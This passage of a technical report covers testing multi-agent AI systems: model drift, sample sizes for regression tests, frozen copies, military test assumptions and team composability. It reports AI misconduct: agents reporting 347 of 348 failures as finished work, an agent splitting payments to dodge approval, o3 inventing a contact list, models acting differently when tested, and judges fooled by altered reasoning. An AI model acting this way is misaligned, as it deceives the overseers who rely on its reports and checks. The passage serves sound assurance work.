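*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated an experiment on language models after a year to see whether its results still held. The models decided whether and how much to invest in a start-up, and only the founder's name and university varied. Of the four models tested in September 2025, providers had since retired two, and a hosting platform had withdrawn a third from the service the study used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original dated name. With identical prompts and 5,400 calls each time, its overall pattern across nine measured effects had changed (*p* = 0.005). The advantage it gave founders from elite universities, for example, fell from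 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. It was 0.38 five weeks later, so the fall was larger than the model's short-term variation. But no change in a single effect remained significant after the strictest correction for testing nine at once. The 2025 run did not log which model had answered, so the cause is unknown.

Other measurements suggest that such changes are fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) hourly for more than four months. They sent a single letter and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. They detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks (about 2.2 per endpoint per year) and 11 across 71 endpoints at Chutes (about 0.8). The method can detect a single step of extra training, so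 some of these changes may have made no practical difference.

An average can also hide a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers from June and August 2026 under the same fixed name. One component of its bias had halved while another was unchanged, and the model had begun refusing two questions about veterinary cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider may point to newer versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

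An agent's behaviour can also change when a supplier edits its prompt, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep replies short, which the company added to its coding assistant's prompt on 16 April 2026. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

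A change to a tool can cause errors when an agent relies on its memory of how the tool used to work. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let agents complete a task and then gave them a similar one after the tool had silently changed. In one case, a calendar renamed its field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted calls that used the old name, but stored the events without participants. In other trials, the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or 4 is the highest.

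| Agent's experience | Success when the documentation omits the meaning |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| From the current version of the tool | 100% |
| From the other version | 23% |

Even when the new field name was in the tool definition, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time. Across the trials with complete documentation, agents reported 347 of their 348 failures as finished work. Xu and colleagues built the test services to fail silently, so a tool that rejects outdated calls would do less harm. But a bank's tool can also accept outdated calls. If a payment agent has paid hundreds of invoices in cents and the tool switches to whole dollars, the agent may keep sending amounts in cents and pay $800,000 on an $8,000 invoice.

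Adding an agent is at least a visible change, but testing only the new agent isn't enough. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* supports a rule from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report that any change in the membership or structure of a group of agents should reopen the assurance of the whole group. It cites an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which produced it less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attackers were looking for a harmful combination, so adding an ordinary agent should carry less risk.

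For the invoice system, an impact analysis might look like this.

| Change | Who knows about it | What to test again | What to leave alone, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader agent's provider updates its model | The provider | All the reader's tests, and the whole chain | The ordinary code that blocks repeated payments, because it doesn't use a model |
| The payment agent's supplier edits its prompt | The supplier | All payment scenarios, including the order of steps | The reader's transcription tests, because the reader never receives that prompt |
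| The bank changes the unit in its payment tool | The bank | Real transfers to a test account, with the agent's saved notes in place | The approver's budget tests, because the approver doesn't call the tool |
| The approver saves a new note | Possibly nobody | The approver's decisions with and without the note | The reader's tests, if the reader can't access the note |
| The company adds an agent that answers merchants' questions | The company | Every handoff to and from it, the interference tests and the whole chain | The bank tool's own checks on its inputs, because the tool is the same |

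The first two rows call for a lot of retesting because a trace can't go inside a model. When programmers change a function in ordinary code, they can list the other functions that call it. A model update or a new line in a prompt can affect anything the agent does, so the trace has to stop at the agent's boundary. Teams can therefore retest less if ordinary code handles the critical checks and each agent has access only to what it needs.

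### How many runs it takes to compare two versions

Once the company has chosen the tests, it has to decide how often to run them. Suppose the current version of the reader agent succeeds on 95% of documents, and the company wants to know whether an update has lowered this to 90%. For a system that handles 1,000 documents a month, that would mean 50 more failures. The number of runs needed of each version is

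*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With 0.95 and 0.90, *n* comes to about 430, or 860 runs in total.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of agents, uses the same formula but tests only whether the new version is worse, which reduces the number to about 340. It also counts only falls of at least a set size, so that a very large test doesn't reject an update over a trivial difference.

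Ten runs of each version are too few to reliably detect a drop in success rate from 95% to 90%. A version that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a failure, and it will do at least as well as the better version in about 52% of such comparisons. Even if the old version never fails, the new one would have to fail at least five of its ten runs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in Fisher's exact test. A version with a true success rate of 90% fails that often in only about one set of ten runs in 600. Ten runs of each version can detect a much larger drop, such as the fall from 100% to 23% after a tool change in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, about 99% of the time.

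The number of runs needed rises quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92.5% takes nearly 1,500 runs of each version. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds the same pattern for scores on agent benchmarks, where detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

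These figures assume independent runs. If the company runs the same 43 invoices ten times each, it learns a lot about those invoices but little about the rest of its post.

A test that finds no difference doesn't show that the versions are equally good, since it may have been too small to detect one. The company can instead design the test to rule out a fall of five points or more. If the versions are equally good, about 300 runs of each will rule out such a fall 80% of the time. A company that compares versions every week at the 5% level will also get two or three false alarms a year, even if nothing changes.

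### Keeping a frozen copy

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, with the same model, configuration and starting memory, and regularly replaying a sample of live inputs through it. The company could send 200 of each month's documents through the frozen copy, connected to a mock bank, and compare its decisions with those of the live system. If the live approver starts approving records that the copy refuses, the live approver's accumulated notes are one likely reason.

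This works only if the model stays available. In Facchini's study, three of the four original models were no longer available after a year. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the fourth in January 2027, giving three months' notice although its policy is generally six. Facchini examined the terms of six firms that provide or host models and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. A company can keep an open-weight model on its own computers, but then it has to maintain them.

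The comparison also fails if the live system and the copy use the same provider's model, because a silent update would change both and their answers would still match. The company should therefore store the approved system's original answers to a fixed set of documents and check the copy against them.

A replay can only return recorded replies, so if the live agent asked a merchant for an invoice number and the copy asks for a delivery date, there is no reply to give it. A disagreement between the two also doesn't show which is right. If the bank has changed its tool, the live agent may have adapted correctly while the copy is out of date. Ariane 5's guidance software was close to a frozen copy of Ariane 4's, and it failed because the rocket had changed.

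### Giving test results an expiry date

New York City's rules on automated hiring tools let employers rely on an independent bias audit for up to a year. Facchini argues that changes to the model, rather than a fixed interval, should trigger a new audit. This is sensible where the company learns of the change, but a fixed date is a useful backstop for changes that nobody announces.

The company can base the retest date on how often changes happen. If an endpoint changes about once a year, at random times, the chance of no change is about 78% over three months and 37% over twelve. With three agents on separate endpoints, the chance that none of the endpoints changes in three months is about 47%. But these figures count every change, including harmless ones, so a short interval will cause some unnecessary testing.

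A test result could expire early if a monitor like the one by Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in the model. They estimate that hourly checks of one endpoint would cost 14 cents a year. In 2025, however, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned the probabilities the monitor needs. The monitor also checks only the model, so it would miss an edit to the supplier's prompt.

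If the retest isn't ready on the expiry date, the agents could keep preparing payments while a clerk approves each one. If the company hasn't set a rule like this in advance, a manager with bills to pay will probably extend the date.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers submit a plan that describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what effect the changes should have on safety. Once the agency has authorised the plan, makers can make those changes without a new application.

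The company could agree a similar plan with its three suppliers. A supplier might be free to reword its prompt or move to a newer model if 300 runs of each version rule out a five-point fall and the new version also passes the payment scenarios. A new tool, a different meaning for a field, a higher payment limit or an additional agent would need full approval. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a model update if it fails conditions like these. The gates work only if the company can stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

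A plan also depends on the quality of its tests. Anthropic's short-reply instruction passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed the loss. The company has since promised to run broader tests on every prompt change, and to use trial periods and gradual release for any change that might reduce quality. The invoice company could also release a new version gradually, starting with 5% of its documents, but at 1,000 documents a month it would take more than eight months to collect 430 runs.

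Small losses can also add up. An update that lowers the success rate by one percentage point has a better than even chance of passing the 300-run test, and ten such updates would lower the rate from 95% to 85%. The company should therefore compare each new version with both the version it replaces and the system the company originally approved.

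## Which assumptions of engineering tests agent systems break

The company can limit its retesting only if the rest of its old results still hold. Every practice in a test campaign depends on conditions like this one, and testers rarely write them down because radars and flight computers usually meet them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, by Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and colleagues, tries to list them. They extracted 240 practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if a document stated or directly implied it, which left eight. They compared these with the properties of agents, such as memory that persists between jobs, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

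This list of assumptions is inferred from descriptions of agents and test methods, not from tests of agents. Public documents also leave out classified programmes and much of what experienced testers do but don't write down. The list is a good guide to what a tester should check in a particular system, but it doesn't measure how far that system departs from the assumptions.

### The eight assumptions

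Testers who try one example from each class of cases, as car engineers do with their scenarios, assume that the system's behaviour is **bounded**, so that the example can represent its class. In one of the review's illustrations, a military planning agent proposes to move a maintenance unit, and also to move the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", but a tester who tries the first learns nothing about the second. In the invoice system, the company might require a person to approve any transfer above €10,000. The payment agent could then pay a €16,000 invoice in two halves without approval, and a tester who checks single transfers of €8,000 would see nothing unusual.

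Testers also assume **specifiable inputs**, meaning they know in advance what will reach the system. If the reader agent may search the web for a missing account number, it chooses some of its own inputs, and a web page can contain text that the model treats as an instruction. Comparisons also become harder to interpret. If the reader makes more mistakes with handwritten invoices than with printed ones, but searches the web only when the handwriting is unclear, the tester can't tell whether the handwriting or the web pages caused the extra mistakes.

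A **fixed integration surface** is a known set of tools, services and other agents that the system can reach. The company may have tested one bank tool, and months later the payment agent may find a refund tool on the same server and start using it.

**Repeatability** means repeated runs are independent samples of the same behaviour. Suppose a tester sends 300 false invoices from one merchant to an agent that approves invoices. After the first, the agent saves a note that this merchant's invoices are false, and it uses the note to refuse the other 299. The tester counts 300 refusals but has tested the agent's judgement only once. Restoring the agent's memory before each run prevents this, but the test then leaves out the notes that accumulate in service.

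Those notes also undermine **lasting evidence**, the assumption that a result stays valid until somebody declares a change. In another example from the review, an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships that is passed from one watch officer to the next. The picture mixes observations with the agent's own inferences, and the new officer can't tell which is which. Likewise, the new account number that the payment agent saved may have come from the merchant, or the agent may have guessed it from an old letter.

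Testers judge behaviour against **stable objectives**. If the approver starts holding back invoices near the end of the month, it may have correctly read an instruction to save cash, or it may have misread an email about something else. The payments are late in both cases, so a tester who sees only the payments can't tell a sensible adjustment from a mistaken goal.

Many test plans count a referral to a person as a safe outcome, which assumes **a human able to supervise**. The clerk has to understand what the agents are doing and have the time and authority to stop them. If the agents are usually right, the clerk gets used to approving their work. The clerk also has the least time to check at month end, when the most records arrive. The remaining assumption is **composability**, that engineers can predict how the whole system will behave from the behaviour of its parts.

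The practices in this report depend on different assumptions. Richard and colleagues group practices by what they measure, such as safety or security, so this table's pairing of practices with assumptions is a judgement based on their list.

| Practice | Assumptions it needs most | How the invoice system could break them |
|---|---|---|
| Interface testing | Specifiable inputs, fixed integration surface | The payment agent starts calling a refund tool that nobody tested |
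| Partitioning | Fixed integration surface | The agents gain a shared folder that the interference test did not cover |
| Fault injection | Bounded behaviour, repeatability | The approver remembers the control run and treats the faulty record differently |
| Simulation | Specifiable inputs, bounded behaviour | The payment agent asks the mock bank a question for which it has no reply |
| Scenario testing | Bounded behaviour, repeatability, stable objectives, a human able to supervise | The approver pursues a different goal, or the clerk approves every referral unread |
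| Retesting | Lasting evidence, composability | The company retests only the reader, though its new wording changes the approver's decisions |

Each of these practices also depends on composability when the company treats a result for one agent as evidence about all three. Simulation also depends on agents behaving the same way in a test as in service, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

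### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Composability requires that each part behave in the whole much as it did alone, and that engineers know how the parts affect one another. For a radar and a brake controller, an interface specification covers the second condition. Agents, however, affect one another through messages that one model writes while the system is running and another interprets, so the approver's score on clean records doesn't carry over to the reader's real output.

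Richard and colleagues describe four ways this goes wrong. A group can behave in a way that nobody can trace to any one member. Outputs that are each sound can contradict each other, as when three agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, and each assumes a different timetable. An error can seem more authoritative as agents pass it on. The way the agents are connected can affect the result as much as the choice of agents.

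Reid and colleagues describe a case in which an error gained authority as it passed between agents. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Testing o3 alone might have revealed its habit of inventing things, but it would not have shown that an empty file could lead three other agents to search for a list that did not exist.

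*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that tests of single agents can't, in general, rule out unsafe groups. It defines a system as unsafe if any of its agents ever requests a program from a set of dangerous ones, and it constructs pairs of agents that are each safe alone on every input but unsafe together. A rough equivalent would be a payment agent that empties the account if another agent sends it a certain code, and an approver that sends the code with some of its records. Neither does harm alone, because the payment agent has no partner to send the code and the approver has no bank login. The paper doesn't estimate how often ordinary agents form such pairs. It also notes that a group of agents is itself just a bigger agent, so testing the whole group avoids this gap but has all the difficulties of testing a single agent.

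### What happens to individual scores in a team

Several experiments compare agents working alone with the same agents working together. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tests 11 models from seven providers, each working alone, with a copy of itself, or with a different model. The agents in a pair had different information about a shared problem. Although a model could solve every problem alone, the pairs did worse than solo agents. Their performance fell as they established what each of them knew, asked for the rest, combined it and worked out the answer again. The size of the loss followed a consistent order by model capability and task type, and could be predicted from features of the conversation. If that holds in other settings, engineers could estimate the loss in advance, and solo scores would still be of some use.

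*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that agents with strong solo results did much worse in simple teamwork, and that the order in which they interacted was a critical factor. A single score for a pair of agents can therefore mislead unless the tester also tries the other order.

A team can also fail to use what one member knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others', and larger teams did worse. This tendency also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead them, so making agents defer to experts could make them easier to deceive. The paper recommends comparing every team with its best single member, a cheap test for any company considering several agents.

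It is less clear whether better models make better teams. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in groups of ten identical agents, with 20 rounds per run and five runs per model, on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping each other. A model's rating on a public leaderboard explained only 2.5% of the variation in how well its group did (*R*² = 0.025, *p* = 0.71). But eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship. The observed correlation was about 0.16, and the true one could plausibly be almost 0.8 in the same direction. *The Collaboration Tax* found that capability mattered in a consistent order, which may be compatible with this result because the tasks and measures differ.

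Teams sometimes beat single agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that the results are mixed and depend heavily on the task. Debate between different agents can improve accuracy, and a team can divide material that is too long for one model. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to check. Independent agents that never saw each other's work made 4.6% more errors than a single agent.

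It may also be possible to measure teamwork as an ability of one model. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) changes one member of a team and keeps the rest fixed, so testers can attribute any difference to that member. In many of the failures, the model had already identified the problem, which suggests that noticing a problem and acting on it need separate tests. For example, one test could check whether a model notices a duplicate invoice, and another whether it stops the payment. A teamwork score should predict a model's behaviour in a team better than an exam score does, although it still applies only to the teammates in the test.

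### What changes when the same agents are connected differently

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) defines the common arrangements. Independent agents work on the same task without exchanging messages, and a fixed rule combines their answers. In a centralised arrangement, specialists work in parallel and send their results to one agent that resolves conflicts. A sequential arrangement is a chain like the invoice system. Decentralised agents discuss the task with each other over several rounds.

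*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an error spreads through these arrangements in the way epidemiologists model an infection. An error grows at first if

*βρ* > *δ*,

where *β* is the rate at which it passes along a connection in each round, *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it, and *ρ* (the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections) measures how strongly the agents feed errors back to one another. The invoice system sends records in one direction only, so *ρ* is 0. An error can travel from the reader to the bank, but it can't grow by going round in circles. If the three agents could all message each other, *ρ* would be 2. With *β* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, errors would then grow by 15% a round. The fitted curves closely followed the measured ones. Errors spread fast through a central agent and more slowly in decentralised groups, but even there the model had them covering 98% of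 the system by the end.

The types of failure differ as well. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) used the failure categories of Cemri and colleagues and found a strong statistical association between a system's arrangement and the type of failure (*χ*² = 409.9). In centralised systems, the central agent and its workers came to differ on what counted as a finished job. Decentralised agents sometimes got stuck waiting for each other. The association doesn't show that the arrangement caused the failures, because frameworks with different arrangements also tend to differ in their prompts and tasks.

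Other figures for the effect of how agents are arranged need more caution. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites a study in which errors rose 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold with a central one. But the same paper proves that if *n* agents each handle one subtask, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent does. A 17.2-fold increase would therefore need at least 18 agents, unless the agents made more errors in a team than alone or the study counted errors differently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports an increase of only 4.6%, so engineers should check what each number counts before planning around it.

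Random variation between runs is another problem. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported improvement was too small to distinguish from this variation.

Safety also depends on more than how agents are connected. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that it depends on those connections and not on the size or alignment of the models, but the evidence from single agents doesn't support so strong a claim. *AgentS4D* (2026) combined models with different harnesses (the software that runs an agent's loop) to make 20 agents, and ran them on 328 cases. Safety depended on the combination, and no choice of model or harness alone removed the unsafe behaviour. Each of the invoice company's agents therefore has the same problem of composition, and a supplier that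 changes its harness should repeat its safety tests even if it keeps the model.

### Who can assemble the whole system for a test

If the group needs its own test, someone has to assemble the group. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Can anyone assemble the whole? | Best available test |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Yes | All the agents and tools in a sandbox, set up as they will be in service |
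| Several organisations share agreed rules | Only by cooperating | Joint tests in a shared environment |
| Nobody governs the whole | No | The company's own agent against hostile strangers |

Even the first tier of testing takes a lot of computation, because problems between agents often need many rounds to appear and a set of single questions won't find them. Testers can keep the early stages small by starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions.

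In the second tier, no participant has access to the others' agents, instructions or logs. The shared rules can require everyone to join tests and provide a place to run them. Without such rules, a company has to imitate the other agents, perhaps with copies of its own. Copies are a weak substitute because they behave like the agent under test and will probably understand its messages better than another company's agent would.

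The third tier has two further problems. A stranger's agent may hide what it can do, and tests can prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. An agent's surroundings can also change after testing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests among a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens.

The invoice company can choose its tier to some extent, because the tier depends on where a company uses its agents, not on how advanced they are. If it runs all three agents itself, it can assemble the whole system. If the suppliers run them as services, it can do so only if each supplier offers a test copy that matches the live version, so the company should ask for one before signing the contracts. If merchants' agents begin to submit invoices and answer questions through a marketplace, the system includes agents that the company can't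 copy. If the reader accepts messages from any agent on the internet, nobody can assemble the whole system.

### Is the difference one of degree?

Engineers who work on large military systems may find much of this familiar. The US Defense Department's 2008 systems engineering guide for systems of systems covers groups of systems that each keep their own owners, budgets and development schedules. It acknowledges that testing is harder when those schedules don't line up and changes can have unintended effects. The same problem led the Navy to test battle groups on land.

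People have always been part of these systems. Officers interpret orders written in ordinary language, choose their own sources, remember the last exercise and change their priorities. By the review's standards, a headquarters staff breaks most of the eight assumptions, yet armed forces have long used exercises to test their staffs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of some 30 researchers and practitioners, accepts that many of its points also apply to conventional systems and match long-standing engineering practice, but says they will probably matter more when systems make decisions with little human oversight.

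Agents are also easier to test than people in one respect. A clerk would remember earlier tests, but a tester can restore an agent's memory to its starting state before each run and repeat the same month-end rush 59 times.

The remaining differences mostly concern things that used to limit the damage. Staff officers who pass a plan around tend to notice when its parts use different dates, and that check disappears when an orchestrator coordinates the work. Agents act faster than people can intervene, and copies of one agent share its flaws. Reid and colleagues add that the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent. These differences are large enough that a company shouldn't assume its old margins of safety still apply. But they don't make agents a wholly new kind of thing to test, and the invoice system is probably more like a busy accounts department than a flight computer.

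### Narrower claims that tests could support

As described in the section on acceptance, Richard and colleagues advise narrowing the claim, and they give ten specific claims that do this. The ten cover every assumption except the human's ability to supervise. The table applies them to the invoice system.

| Claim | In the invoice system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have a limited role and setting | They pay euro invoices under €20,000 from listed merchants | A battlefield is much harder to delimit than a supplier list |
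| Testers can recognise a bad path even if the result looks right | Logs reveal any payment made before approval | Automatic judges make mistakes, and a hostile agent can mislead them |
| Software checks important actions against rules | Code refuses a second payment of the same invoice | A rule is more precise than the goal it stands for |
| Testers can tell a real change from random variation | A fall from 98 refusals in 100 to 84 counts as a change | A stable average can hide unstable individual cases |
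| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Removing one saved note restores the refusals | Few systems record where each note came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the old information | A withdrawn account number disappears from every agent's notes | Agents may act before the correction arrives |
| The assembled system earns its own evidence | The three agents together pay 300 invoices correctly | The number of combinations grows quickly |
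| Testers can observe the agents' messages to each other | The company logs every handoff and tests altered versions | No specification lists what the messages may contain |
| Testers can trace a failure and follow how an error spreads | A planted wrong amount is visible at each step | Checks catch malformed records more easily than plausible wrong ones |
| Testers can detect new group behaviour | Monitoring shows that the agents have begun to skip a step | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

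Richard and colleagues are most hopeful about the first four, if the methods mature. Many of the methods they examined exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Their remark about misleading a judge is based on an experiment in which researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions unchanged. The judge's false positives rose by up to 90%. A log of actions is therefore better evidence than the agent's own account of them. For the invoice company, the third claim is the easiest to support, because ordinary code can enforce the rule.

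Richard and colleagues left human supervision out of the ten claims because it needs experiments with people, which their review didn't cover. The company can run a simple experiment, a version of which Reid and colleagues recommend, by mixing 20 records with known errors into a normal month's referrals and counting how many the clerk stops. It should repeat the count during the month-end rush, because a clerk who catches 18 on a quiet day may catch far fewer with 40 questions an hour.
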